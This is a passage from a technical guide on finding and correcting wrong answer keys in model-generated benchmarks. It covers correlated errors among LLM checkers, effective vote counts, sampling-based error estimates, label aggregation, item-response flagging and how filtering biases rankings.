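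The depreciation item from the start shows why the floor would miss many wrong keys. A generator that subtracts a flat $1,000 a year accepts the claim that the machine is worth $7,000 after three years and rejects any other amount. A checker with the same misconception does the same. Neither contradicts itself, so the wrong key adds nothing to the floor. Repeated-answer filters also leave stable mistakes like this in place, so the floor would probably reveal least on a test that a builder has already filtered.

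Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels, the only certain upper limit on false agreement is the rate at which the two models agree on a claim, whether or not they are right. That limit is too loose to be useful. The lower limit also requires that the two claims in each pair can't both be true. If a careless rewording makes both true, two models can accept both without making a mistake.

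Contradictions show how many shared errors there must be, but not which other claims are shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues therefore tried to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. Using mass-mean probes, a classifier trained on labelled examples from the same data set ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time. On data sets it hadn't seen, this fell to about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

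Reading both models' internal activity did not improve on reading the better model's alone. The best ranking, at 90%, came from stronger probes trained just to recognise true claims. This again favors accuracy, because a more capable reader found the weaker readers' shared mistakes better than a method designed around the pair did.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

A builder who adds more checkers hopes that one will catch what another misses. The *effective number of votes* expresses how much a panel's errors overlap. If *k* models have the same error variance and an average error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of one model. For independent models it would be 1/k. The panel is therefore as steady as this number of independent models:

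effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five models with an average correlation of ρ = 0.39 provide 5/(1 + 4 × 0.39) = 1.95 effective votes. As the panel grows with the same average correlation, the number of effective votes approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 2.56.

| Models | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
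| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural-language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct.

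The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models amounted to 2.18 effective votes. Five of them alone provided 1.96. Two other sets of inference questions gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and choosing the better of two responses gave 1.99. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Model family mattered little here too. On the main task, correlations within a family were only 0.05 higher than those between families, and the three most similar pairs all crossed families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that changing the family, instructions or training seed didn't remove shared errors, though its ten open-weight judges did somewhat better, amounting to 3.51 effective votes.

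The panel's majority vote was no real improvement on the best single model. It scored 72.0% on the main task, against 71.8% for Qwen3-32B, and on the other three tasks the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A builder would need labelled items to know which model was best. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. The majority label on those items may be only the more popular of two reasonable readings, so models that all prefer the other reading appear to share an error. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, so ambiguity explains some of the overlap but not most of it.

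Human annotators also fall well short of full independence by this measure. Kohli estimates that ten of them would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, even though the calculation draws their labels independently. Their errors correlate because some items mislead most readers. A fair standard for nine models is therefore about four to six effective votes.

### Thirty-two newer models

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave the same three collections of inference questions to 32 mostly newer models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. The panels provided 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. On a fourth task, judging whether online comments are toxic, a different panel of 32 provided 1.68.

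These figures imply average error correlations of 0.43 to 0.49 on the inference tasks, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in Kohli's panel. On all three tasks, the 32 newer models gave fewer effective votes than the nine older ones. This supports the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues saw in earlier models, where errors became more alike as models improved, although the two panels also differed in which companies they included.

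Other ways of counting give higher numbers for the panel. Li and colleagues also estimated that it would take between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people to match the full spread of human labels as closely as the 32 models did. A measure of how varied the models' departures from the human labels were gave 4.2 to 6.5. The count based on errors is the relevant one for an answer key with one right answer per question.

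The choice of models mattered more than the number of models. Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five and of seven with the panel of the most accurate individual models. Swapping at most two members of that panel could raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and the variety measure by 25 to 56%. The removed models ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the added ones between 15th and 32nd. Once a panel has a few strong models, another like them may add less than a weaker model that makes different mistakes.

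The gains in accuracy are less certain than the gains in variety. They are between one and eleven items out of 1,000, and Li and colleagues used the same items to pick the best of several thousand panels and to score it, so some panel would have come out slightly ahead by luck.

### A panel that checked model-written labels

Neither study had models check answer keys. The closest large case is *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a data set from Amazon. A generator wrote each product description to fit a planned label, which said whether the text supports a stated feature such as a color, contradicts it or does neither. Seven models, each with three sets of instructions, then judged all 12,726 items, and an expert decided the 1,416 cases where the majority disagreed with the label.

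The 21 combinations had an average error correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding models improved accuracy more than adding prompts. Three models from different families, each with one set of instructions, were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three sets of instructions.

Scarinci and colleagues report that the panel outperformed every individual judge, contrary to Kohli's result. But the panel's majority had already approved the reference labels for 89% of the items, which gives the panel an advantage in the comparison.

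Their audit is better evidence. An expert reviewed 400 items on which the majority had agreed with the label and overturned 12 of the labels. None of the 12 was among the 100 items on which all 21 combinations agreed, although a sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. They estimate that the panel and the expert together cut the share of wrong labels from 9.5% to 2.1%.

A builder checking exam questions should expect less benefit than Amazon got. Many of Amazon's wrong labels presumably arose because the generator wrote a description that didn't fit its plan. A checker can catch that by reading the description, even if it has no information the generator lacks. When a key is wrong because the generator has a fact wrong, the checker needs the correct fact to catch the error.

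### Majority votes and unanimous approval

The effective number of votes measures how steady an average is, but a screen doesn't average votes. Its results depend on whether one objection is enough to stop an item. The beta-binomial, a standard statistical model, can estimate how much difference that makes. It lets questions vary in difficulty but treats all the language models as equally accurate. It fits Kohli's data well. With an average error rate of 32% and a correlation of 0.39, it predicts that all nine models would be wrong on 4.7% of items (the actual figure was 5.1%) and all nine right on 28.8% (actually 29.0%).

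Suppose that the generator and every checker are wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.39 between each pair, and that all wrong answers to a question are the same. If every checker must approve an item, the beta-binomial gives these results:

| Checkers | Wrong keys that pass | Correct keys stopped | Wrong keys among items that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 45% | 6% | 5.1% |
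| 2 | 27% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 19% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 11% | 18% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 6% | 23% | 0.8% |

A majority vote catches far fewer wrong keys than acting on any objection. A single checker passes 45% of wrong keys, and a majority of three or five passes 44%. Adding checkers to a majority vote mainly reduces the number of correct keys rejected. A majority of five rejects only 3% of them, about half as many as a single checker. A builder who wants to find wrong keys should act on any objection.

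The last rows of the table are the least certain because they depend on the assumption that there are no questions every model is sure to get wrong. If a test has even a few such questions, their wrong keys are part of what Liu calls the shared-error floor and remain no matter how many checkers the builder adds. A checker from the generator's own family would also pass more wrong keys than the table suggests.

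### A rule for choosing checkers

A builder should minimise the share of the generator's wrong answers that a checker accepts, because this share reflects both the checker's accuracy and how much it differs from the generator. To measure it, the builder can collect about 100 questions that the generator gets wrong, with expert-checked keys, and give them to each candidate. With 100 questions, a rate near 25% has a standard error of about four points, which is small enough to distinguish a checker that accepts 15% from one that accepts 35%, but not one that accepts 22% from one that accepts 29%. The builder should also test the candidates on questions that the generator gets right, to see how many correct keys each would dispute.

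If no such questions are available, the best first choice is the most accurate model outside the generator's family. A model from the same family is better only if it is clearly more accurate. If a checker from the generator's family is wrong 5% of the time, a checker from another family can be wrong about 8% of the time and do equally well, provided that switching families lowers the correlation by 0.10, as in Gorbett and colleagues' mass-mean results. If switching lowers the correlation by only 0.05, as in Kohli's results, that error rate falls to about 6%.

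The builder should choose a second checker based on how many wrong answers it rejects among those the first one accepted, rather than on its overall accuracy. To choose a third, the builder should test candidates on the wrong answers that the first two both accepted. Running a model already on the panel with another prompt is a poor substitute for adding a new model.

The right number of checkers depends on what happens to disputed items. In a test of 1,000 items with the rates in the table, the first checker disputes 55 wrong keys and 55 correct ones. The third disputes another 8 wrong keys and 28 correct ones, and the sixth to ninth together dispute about 6 more wrong keys and 51 more correct ones. A builder who drops disputed items should stop at two or three checkers, since each further one mostly removes items with correct keys. If experts review the disputed items, up to five checkers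 can be worthwhile, because one in six of the items that the fourth and fifth add for review still has a wrong key.

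## Estimating the wrong keys that agreement misses

A builder who reviews only disputed items will miss every wrong key that all the checking models accept. The builder also can't work out how many such keys there are from the number of wrong keys among the disputed items. If experts review 100 disputed items and correct 40 keys, the 900 undisputed items could contain no wrong keys or 100, and the review would have found the same 40.

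Items on which models agree can contain many errors. For example, all nine of Kohli's models chose the same wrong label on 51 items, and reviewing only the items on which the models disagreed would have missed them. However, people were also divided on many of those 51 items.

Using stronger models doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Asking models about both a claim and its opposite exposes only the shared errors where the models contradict themselves.

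To estimate how many of the agreed items have wrong keys, the builder has to draw a random sample of them and have it checked by people or by a method that doesn't depend on a model's answers.

### Sampling the agreed items

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. The checking models' answers differ from the key on 100 items, and experts review all of those. The experts also review a random 150 of the 900 items where the answers match the key, and find three wrong keys. That is 2% of the sample, so the 900 items probably contain about 18 wrong keys, about 15 of them among the 750 that nobody has reviewed.

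This estimate rests on only three wrong keys, so chance affects it a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.4% to 5.7%, or 4 to 52 wrong keys among the 900. The experts saw a sixth of all the agreed items, and allowing for this narrows the range slightly, to between 5 and 48.

Some keys could still be wrong even if the sample contained no wrong keys. If 2% of the keys were wrong, a sample of 150 would have about a 5% chance (0.98¹⁵⁰) of missing them all. So a clean sample of 150 is still compatible with an error rate of about 2%, or 18 wrong keys. In general, a clean sample of *n* items rules out error rates above roughly 3/*n*.

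| Agreed items sampled | Wrong keys found | 95% range for all 900 | Upper limit if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 to 96 | 52 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 to 63 | 27 |
| 150 | 3 | 4 to 52 | 18 |
| 300 | 6 | 7 to 39 | 9 |

By the same calculation, the 12 wrong labels among the 400 in Amazon's SynthAVE audit give a 95% range of about 1.6 to 5.2%.

The sample has to be random. An expert who picks suspicious-looking items will find more wrong keys per hour, but can't use that count to estimate how many keys in the whole test are wrong. A test builder can check both a random sample and the suspicious-looking items, as long as the two counts stay separate.

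Experts' mistakes matter more than usual because wrong keys are rare. An expert who wrongly rejects one correct key in 100 will reject one or two correct keys in a sample of 150, which is a lot compared with the three wrong keys in the example. A second expert should check every rejected key. Experts also overlook some wrong keys. If they miss one in five, the estimate of 18 should be about 22.

### Correcting the scores

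After the builder fixes every wrong key the experts found, about 15 wrong keys probably remain, or 1.5% of the test. By the score formula, these can change a model's score by at most 1.5 points in either direction, and the gap between two models by at most 3 points. At the top of the range, 49 would remain, and the limits would be 4.9 and 9.8 points.

The sample can also be used to correct each model's score directly. The builder marks the model's answers to the 150 sampled items twice, first with the recorded keys and then with the experts' keys, and counts the points gained and lost. If the score uses the corrected keys for disputed items and the recorded keys for agreed ones, then

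corrected score = score + (agreed items / all items) × (points gained − points lost) / (items sampled)

Suppose a model related to the generator scores 82% and matches all three of the wrong keys in the sample. Its correction is 0.9 × (−3/150), or −1.8 points, which lowers its score to 80.2%. An unrelated model scores 80%. It matches one of the wrong keys and answers the other two items correctly, so it gains 0.6 points and ends at 80.6%.

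The correction reverses the ranking of the two models, but only because of three items. The corrected gap is 0.4 points, and the audit alone contributes a standard error of more than 1.5 points. The builder has learned that the related model's lead is unreliable, but not which model is better.

Statisticians have developed refined versions of this correction, including prediction-powered inference. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, point out that these methods are valid because of how the sample was drawn and don't assume anything about how the models make mistakes. They therefore work even when every model makes the same errors.

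### Checks that don't rely on a model's belief

Expert time is expensive, so builders look for cheaper checks that the generator's mistakes can't influence. One is to compute the answer with a program. For the depreciation item, a program that takes 10% off the remaining value each year shows that the key is wrong. But if the generator writes the program, the program may subtract a flat $1,000 each year and reproduce the wrong key. Running a program prevents arithmetic slips, but it prevents a misreading only if someone other than the generator decides what to compute.

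A program can also check the wrong thing. In one part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, programs decide which response obeys an instruction. Land and Bikel's audit flagged 21% of those items as probably mislabelled, compared with 5% of all the items it analysed. They describe a recurring fault in such labels, where the preferred response follows the instruction literally but the rejected one better serves its purpose.

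Another check is to trace the key to its source. Land and Bikel give the example of a question that asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path. The answer in the original collection, SciBench, is 209.1 metres, and working out the integral confirms it. The key became 198.7 metres when the question was turned into a ten-option item for MMLU-Pro, and a later benchmark, JudgeBench, copied the wrong key. Anyone who had looked up the original would have caught the error.

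Tracing fails when the source is wrong. One question in the school mathematics test GSM8K is how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. Its key is 150, but the correct answer is 240. A multiple-choice version copied the key and didn't include 240 among the options. A generator can also misread an accurate source, so someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the key. A checking model might misread the passage in the same way.

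The most general check is for an expert to answer the item without seeing the key. An expert who first reads the key and a fluent explanation may only check whether the explanation makes sense, and so adopt its mistake. In Land and Bikel's audit, GPT-5.4 judged each recorded answer after reading other models' arguments for and against it. People who reviewed its verdicts found that it sometimes sided with the arguments for the recorded answer when another answer was also acceptable. This evidence of the risk is indirect and only suggestive about human experts, because the judge was a model.

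Blind review also has limits, because experts can share a popular misconception and some questions have no clear answer. Zhang and Martinez used labels that at least two people had assigned and a third had settled, but still found cases that were hard to decide. When an expert's answer differs from the key, a second expert can compare the two answers without knowing which is the key.

### Program tests that repeat a mistake

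In a programming benchmark, the answer key is usually a set of tests, each with an input and an expected output. Running a program against the tests shows whether its outputs match the expected ones, but if a model supplied the expected outputs, they may contain that model's mistakes.

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models to write tests for short programming tasks. They varied what the models saw and counted a test as correct if a correct program passed it.

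| What the model saw | Correct tests |
|---|---|
| task description only | 72% |
| task description and correct code | 74% |
| task description and incorrect code | 47% |
| incorrect code only | 47% |

Showing the models incorrect code made their tests much worse, even when they also had the description. Showing them correct code hardly helped, so a builder who doubts the code can give the model only the description without making the tests much worse. When GPT-4 had the description, at least 97% of its faulty tests on one of the benchmarks had a wrong expected output rather than an invalid input.

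Incorrect code misled the models less when they had written it themselves. Their own incorrect code lowered test accuracy by 8.5 points compared with correct code, while incorrect code from elsewhere lowered it by 17.1 points. This difference may not hold for tasks that a model always misunderstands, because the comparison used only tasks for which the model had written both correct and incorrect code.

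Those models are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In their terms, a test *triggers* a fault if the faulty program gives a different output from a correct one, and *detects* the fault if the test's expected output also shows that the program is wrong. Model-written tests triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1 to 2%, mainly because the expected outputs were wrong.

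Hamidi and colleagues chose faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests would trigger. They then had a model write new expected outputs from the task description, without seeing the faulty code. Detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case it rose from 1% to 28.6%, but most faults still went undetected. Detection rates would be higher for ordinary faults, which more tests trigger.

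A model can misread the description even when it hasn't seen any code. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid model-written tests. In 28 of them, the model expected behaviour that the description never requested. In another 15 it misunderstood what the function should do, and in 12 it misread an unusual case. The paper's remedy is to keep tests that agree with separately generated code. This catches mistakes that appear only in the tests, but a model that misreads the description the same way twice will write tests and code that agree.

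*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) proposes a remedy for code that has no description. A model first describes what the code is supposed to do, then writes tests from that description without the code. This can help if the model works out what the programmer intended, but a description of faulty code may include the fault. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still requires a person, and warns against treating a passing test suite as proof of correctness.

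Comparing many models' programs is also a weaker check than it seems. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) recorded which test cases each incorrect program passed and failed on 200 competition problems. Most pairs of model-written programs had the same result on more than 90% of the test cases (a similarity above 0.8). Programs written by people varied much more. Part of this difference may arise because two nearly correct programs pass most of the same tests even if they fail for different reasons.

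An established benchmark's tests can miss faults too. Land and Bikel found a JavaScript function that was supposed to return two counts but returned only the second because of a mistake in its last line. It passed the benchmark's tests, so the benchmark recorded it as the correct solution.

### Estimating accuracy from votes alone

Some statistical methods are meant to estimate how often each model is wrong without known answers. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known one in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true answer to each question, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each model's error rate by comparing the model's answers with the guesses, and uses those error rates to weight the votes and improve the guesses. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

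The method assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is known. If so, raters who often agree must usually be right, because independent mistakes would rarely coincide. This reasoning fails when raters share errors, because they can then agree on a wrong answer.

Suppose three models answer 1,000 true-or-false questions, half of them true. On 900 ordinary questions, each model is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The other 100 questions are traps that all three models get wrong. All three models will agree on about 757 questions (657 ordinary ones and the 100 traps) and split two to one on the other 243.

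If all three models have the same error rate *p* and their errors are independent, they should split on a fraction 3p(1 − p) of the questions. Setting this equal to 0.243 gives *p* = 0.089. This is what happens when the method is applied to the example:

| | Dawid and Skene's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 91% | 81% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.1% | 13% |

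The estimate fits the votes perfectly, so they show no sign of a problem. If the 100 traps were replaced with 100 easy questions that every model gets right, the pattern of votes would be the same, but each model's accuracy would be 91%. No method that uses only the votes can distinguish the two tests. Reviewing 50 of the unanimous answers would distinguish them almost every time, because about one in eight would be wrong in the first test and almost none in the second.

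Weighting the votes this way did not help Kohli's panel either. On the main task, Dawid and Skene's method gave the right label for 70.7% of the items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

Later methods also estimate each question's difficulty, but most still assume independent errors, according to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). That paper proposes a model in which the votes can depend on one another. Even with this model, a builder in the example above would still need some known answers to tell traps from easy questions.

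A single measure of how strongly judges' errors correlate isn't enough to correct for those errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that when only some of the judges share a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. It recommends using a small set of trusted labels to estimate the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

### Asking one model ten times

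Zhang and Martinez studied the same problem for repeated judgments from one model. They used 250 answers to reasoning questions, each labeled correct or incorrect by humans. Seven open-weight models each accepted or rejected every answer ten times under each of three prompts. A checking model does a similar task when it approves or rejects a proposed key.

The repeated verdicts were so similar that, on the main set of questions, ten gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard statistical model in the style of Dawid and Skene treated this consistency as accuracy. It estimates a false acceptance rate (how often the checker approves a wrong answer) and a false rejection rate (how often the checker rejects a right one). In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the statistical model underestimated the sum of the two rates, typically by 0.31. Its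 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the true value.

Zhang and Martinez replaced it with a beta-binomial model, which has one extra parameter for how strongly the repeated verdicts on an item correlate. Estimating this parameter requires at least five verdicts per item. On the main set, the new 95% intervals contained the actual false acceptance rate about 90% of the time, partly because they were very wide, averaging 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a harder set, they contained the actual rate only 57% of the time.

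The new model works less well when a checker almost always repeats its verdict. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a true total error rate of 0.25, the model still underestimated that rate by 0.19. Such high correlations are realistic, since six of the seven models had correlations above 0.7 under the standard prompt.

The method also needs a checker that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and Martinez measure this ability with the *acceptance gap*, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The table shows how the new model's results depend on this gap. The ranking score is the chance that the method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

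| Acceptance gap | Ranking score | Average error in the estimated share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| above 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

A builder can't tell which row applies without some known answers. When a checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, the method ranks them in reverse. This could happen on filtered items if the remaining wrong keys are mostly ones the checker accepts.

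When Zhang and Martinez revealed the truth for 10% of the items, the average error in the estimated share of right answers fell from 0.12 to 0.03 for checkers with a positive gap. Their revealed items had nearly the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full set, so a random sample would help somewhat less. The known answers didn't improve the ranking of the other items, so a builder can learn roughly how many keys are wrong from a small sample, but not which ones.

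The study compares each model only with itself, so it doesn't show how to tell shared mistakes from shared right answers when different models agree. Zhang and Martinez recommend methods like prediction-powered inference instead if the goal is just to estimate an error rate and a random labelled sample is available.

### Finding items on which stronger models do worse

Land and Bikel looked for individual wrong keys instead of estimating an overall rate. They used item response theory, which testing experts developed to analyse human exams. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties together, from a table of who answered which questions correctly.

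In their version, a model with ability θ matches the key with probability

c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *e* is the constant (about 2.718), *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Very weak models match the key with probability *c*, and very strong ones with probability *d*. For a sound item, *d* should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models should match it less often, because they are more likely to know the right answer.

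Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. They flag the item if the second version explains the answers better, and rank flagged items by how much better. They applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks. Filtering left 19,164 of the 20,986 items, and the method flagged 874.

The results were judged against labels that GPT-5.4 gave each item after reading other models' arguments, except that the expert-written GPQA keys were assumed to be correct. The table compares the paper's ranking with two simpler ones. The first column leaves out items with no single right answer, and the second counts them as faults.

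| Items ranked by | Wrong keys in the top 200 | Wrong or debatable keys in the top 874 |
|---|---|---|
| the two fits | 95% | 81% |
| how often the ten strongest models reject the key | 92% | 79% |
| how often all the models reject the key | 74% | 66% |

The statistical method is only slightly better than counting the strongest models' objections, which a builder can do in a spreadsheet. It also needs a large panel. With all 114 models, 98% of its top 100 items had wrong keys. This fell to 85% with 15 models and to 71% with seven, which is slightly worse than the simple count.

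Land and Bikel report that about 3% of the unflagged items also had wrong or debatable keys. There were more than 18,000 unflagged items, so the method missed about 550 faulty ones, compared with about 700 that it flagged. It therefore missed roughly 40% of the items that GPT-5.4 itself judged faulty.

It could have missed more, because GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the strong models on the panel. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that this doesn't rule out biases shared across the panel. People also reviewed the flagged items with the strongest evidence against their keys, but checking all of the roughly 20,000 items by hand was impractical.

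When an item's key is wrong and strong models give the same wrong answer, the item will look hard but sound. The invented figures below show how often models of different ability match three keys.

| Item | Weak models | Average models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key, hard question | 30% | 55% | 90% |
| Wrong key that strong models reject | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| Wrong key that strong models share | 30% | 55% | 90% |

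The method flags the second item but can't tell the third from the first. If every model makes the same mistake, the item doesn't reach the analysis. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, since such items don't measure differences in ability. The shared answer matched the recorded one on all but 27 of these, which they inspected by hand, so any wrong keys among the matching items would have gone unnoticed.

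The method can also flag correct keys. It flagged six of 165 GPQA items for which two experts had independently reached the recorded answer. Land and Bikel suggest that weak models guess on such questions while stronger ones choose the same plausible wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key. They therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to change its key.

New models can improve the results after a test is published, because the analysis needs only a record of which items each model got right. A future model that avoids a mistake shared by today's best models will reject the wrong key. With enough such models on the panel, the method could flag an item that it now accepts.

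## Writing, scoring and reporting a test so that its author gains less

Some wrong answer keys will remain after any audit, so a builder also has to limit how much one model family can gain from them. That gain depends on who supplies the keys, how many models write the items, which models filter the items, and which items count towards each model's score.

### Choosing who supplies the key

When a model supplies the answer key, related models gain from the key's errors, even if a different model wrote the questions. Having a second model supply the key may therefore only move the advantage to another model family.

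| Who supplies the key | Benefit | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator | cheapest | experts must audit the result | its relatives get credit for sharing its mistakes |
| Another model | avoids mistakes that only the generator makes | more model calls | its own relatives gain, and mistakes common to both models stay |
| A program | no slips in calculation | works only where a program can compute the answer | whoever writes the program misreads the question |
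| Existing annotations | mistakes have little to do with the test-takers' | covers only what people have already annotated | annotators make mistakes, and a generator can misread them |

*SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) uses existing annotations to build a benchmark that tests whether models can follow a person's movements in video from a camera the person is wearing. The videos came with timed descriptions of what the wearer did. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked a suitable stretch of these descriptions and turned it into a question, following a fixed pattern for each type of task. In one pattern, the model being tested must say what the person does right after, for example, the first of several times they open the refrigerator. The correct answer comes from the description of the next action, and at least two of the three wrong options come from what the person did after the other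 openings.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the 37 models that took the test. If it copies the key from a description, it can't record its own false belief as the answer, so this design removes the most direct way for the test's writer and its takers to share a wrong answer. But Gemini still chose the stretch of video and the opening to ask about, and worded the key and the options. It also had some freedom with the third wrong option, which only had to be a concrete action that could have happened at that moment.

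For a separate training set of 28,596 questions, Tashkovska and colleagues used fixed rules to search the annotations for set phrases, partly to avoid the bias of letting a model choose the material. A test builder could do the same, but the rules would find only events that the annotators had described in those phrases.

Keys from annotations still need checking. Of the 2,127 SOMA questions that reached human review, the reviewer accepted 945 unchanged, modified 586 and deleted 596, so more than half weren't usable as Gemini had written them. These figures don't show how many keys were wrong, since the reviewer could also object to ambiguous wording or to where a clip began and ended.

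### One generator or several

If generators from several families write a test, each family has an advantage on only part of it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong, and models match 60% of the wrong keys from their own family and 30% of those from other families. The table shows how many percentage points each model gets from wrong keys if one generator writes the whole test, and if five generators from different families write 200 items each.

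| Test-taker | One generator | Five generators |
|---|---|---|
| From the first generator's family | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| From the family of one of the other four | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| From a family that wrote no items | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A model that knows all 100 right answers | 0 | 0 |

The largest gap between families falls from 3.0 points to 0.6. This kind of dilution explains most of the improvement in Yuan and colleagues' mixed tests. But the test still has 100 wrong keys, and the best model still loses a point on each. If all five generators make the same mistake, mixing them treats their families equally but leaves the key wrong. Dropping a generator's most repetitive texts, as Xu and colleagues did, also treats models more equally but can't correct a key.

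Mixing generators can even make the keys less accurate. The generators in *SILENCER* differed in how many of their keys were right, so replacing the best one with an equal mix would have produced more wrong keys. That may be worth it in a test meant to compare model families, but accurate keys matter more in a test meant to show whether a model is good enough for a task.

### Removing items that a model answers correctly

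Builders often make a test harder by removing the items that existing models get right. This penalises the models used to filter the items. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that when each correct answer from a panel of models counts as a vote to remove an item, a model's own vote can never raise its score on the remaining items, provided that the same answers are used for filtering and scoring.

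The proof compares two panels that differ in one seat, held by either model M or an outsider. The swap matters only for items on which M and the outsider disagree and the other votes are close enough for this one to decide the result. Of these items, the panel with M keeps the ones M fails and drops the ones M solves.

Suppose 400 items remain when M votes, and M solves 120 of them, or 30%. If the outsider votes instead, the test loses 20 items that M fails and gains 20 that M solves. M then solves 140 of 400, or 35%, so voting lowered its score by five percentage points.

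Li measured this penalty by drawing random panels from stored results of mostly older models. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, a model lost 4.1 points by voting on a panel of eight and 0.4 points on a panel of 96. On MMLU it lost 6.5 points on a panel of eight and 1.0 on a panel of 64. A larger panel therefore reduces the penalty but requires more model runs.

Models that didn't vote can also lose points if they are related to models that did. Li compared eight-model panels that had four members from one line of models with panels that had only one. Models from that line outside the panel scored about 0.7 points lower on the items kept by the panels with four. This is much smaller than the penalty for voting, so leaving the models that voted out of the ranking removes most of the problem.

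Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) had seen the same pattern in earlier models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, they filtered four language-understanding data sets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Test-takers that came from the same pretrained model as the filter fell several places in the ranking, unless they were already near the bottom, and none rose. Rankings also changed with the choice of filter, especially when a strong filter left only items on which every model scored close to chance.

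Items that a model gets wrong are also more likely to be flawed. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters kept more of the items on which human annotators had disagreed. A filter can also raise the share of wrong keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and that the filtering model matches 80% of the correct keys and 40% of the wrong ones. Removing every item on which it matches the key leaves 190 items with correct keys and 30 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 14%. The filter also removes 20 wrong keys that related models might have matched, so the test becomes fairer to other model families but less accurate. Experts should therefore check the keys after this kind of filtering.

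Test builders still select items this way. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), linguists wrote correct and incorrect sentences in 30 languages and selected those that were hardest for current frontier models to judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of more than 50 models scored 0.36, and most were near chance. Small differences can easily decide the ranking of models with such close scores.

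Filtering doesn't always change a ranking much. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of 23,250 questions about images to 7,262 by removing those that were too easy or that models could answer without looking closely at the image. The average score of 27 models fell by 20 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98, and the top three stayed the same. The range of scores also widened, so the models weren't bunched together near chance.

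### Using the generator as a filter

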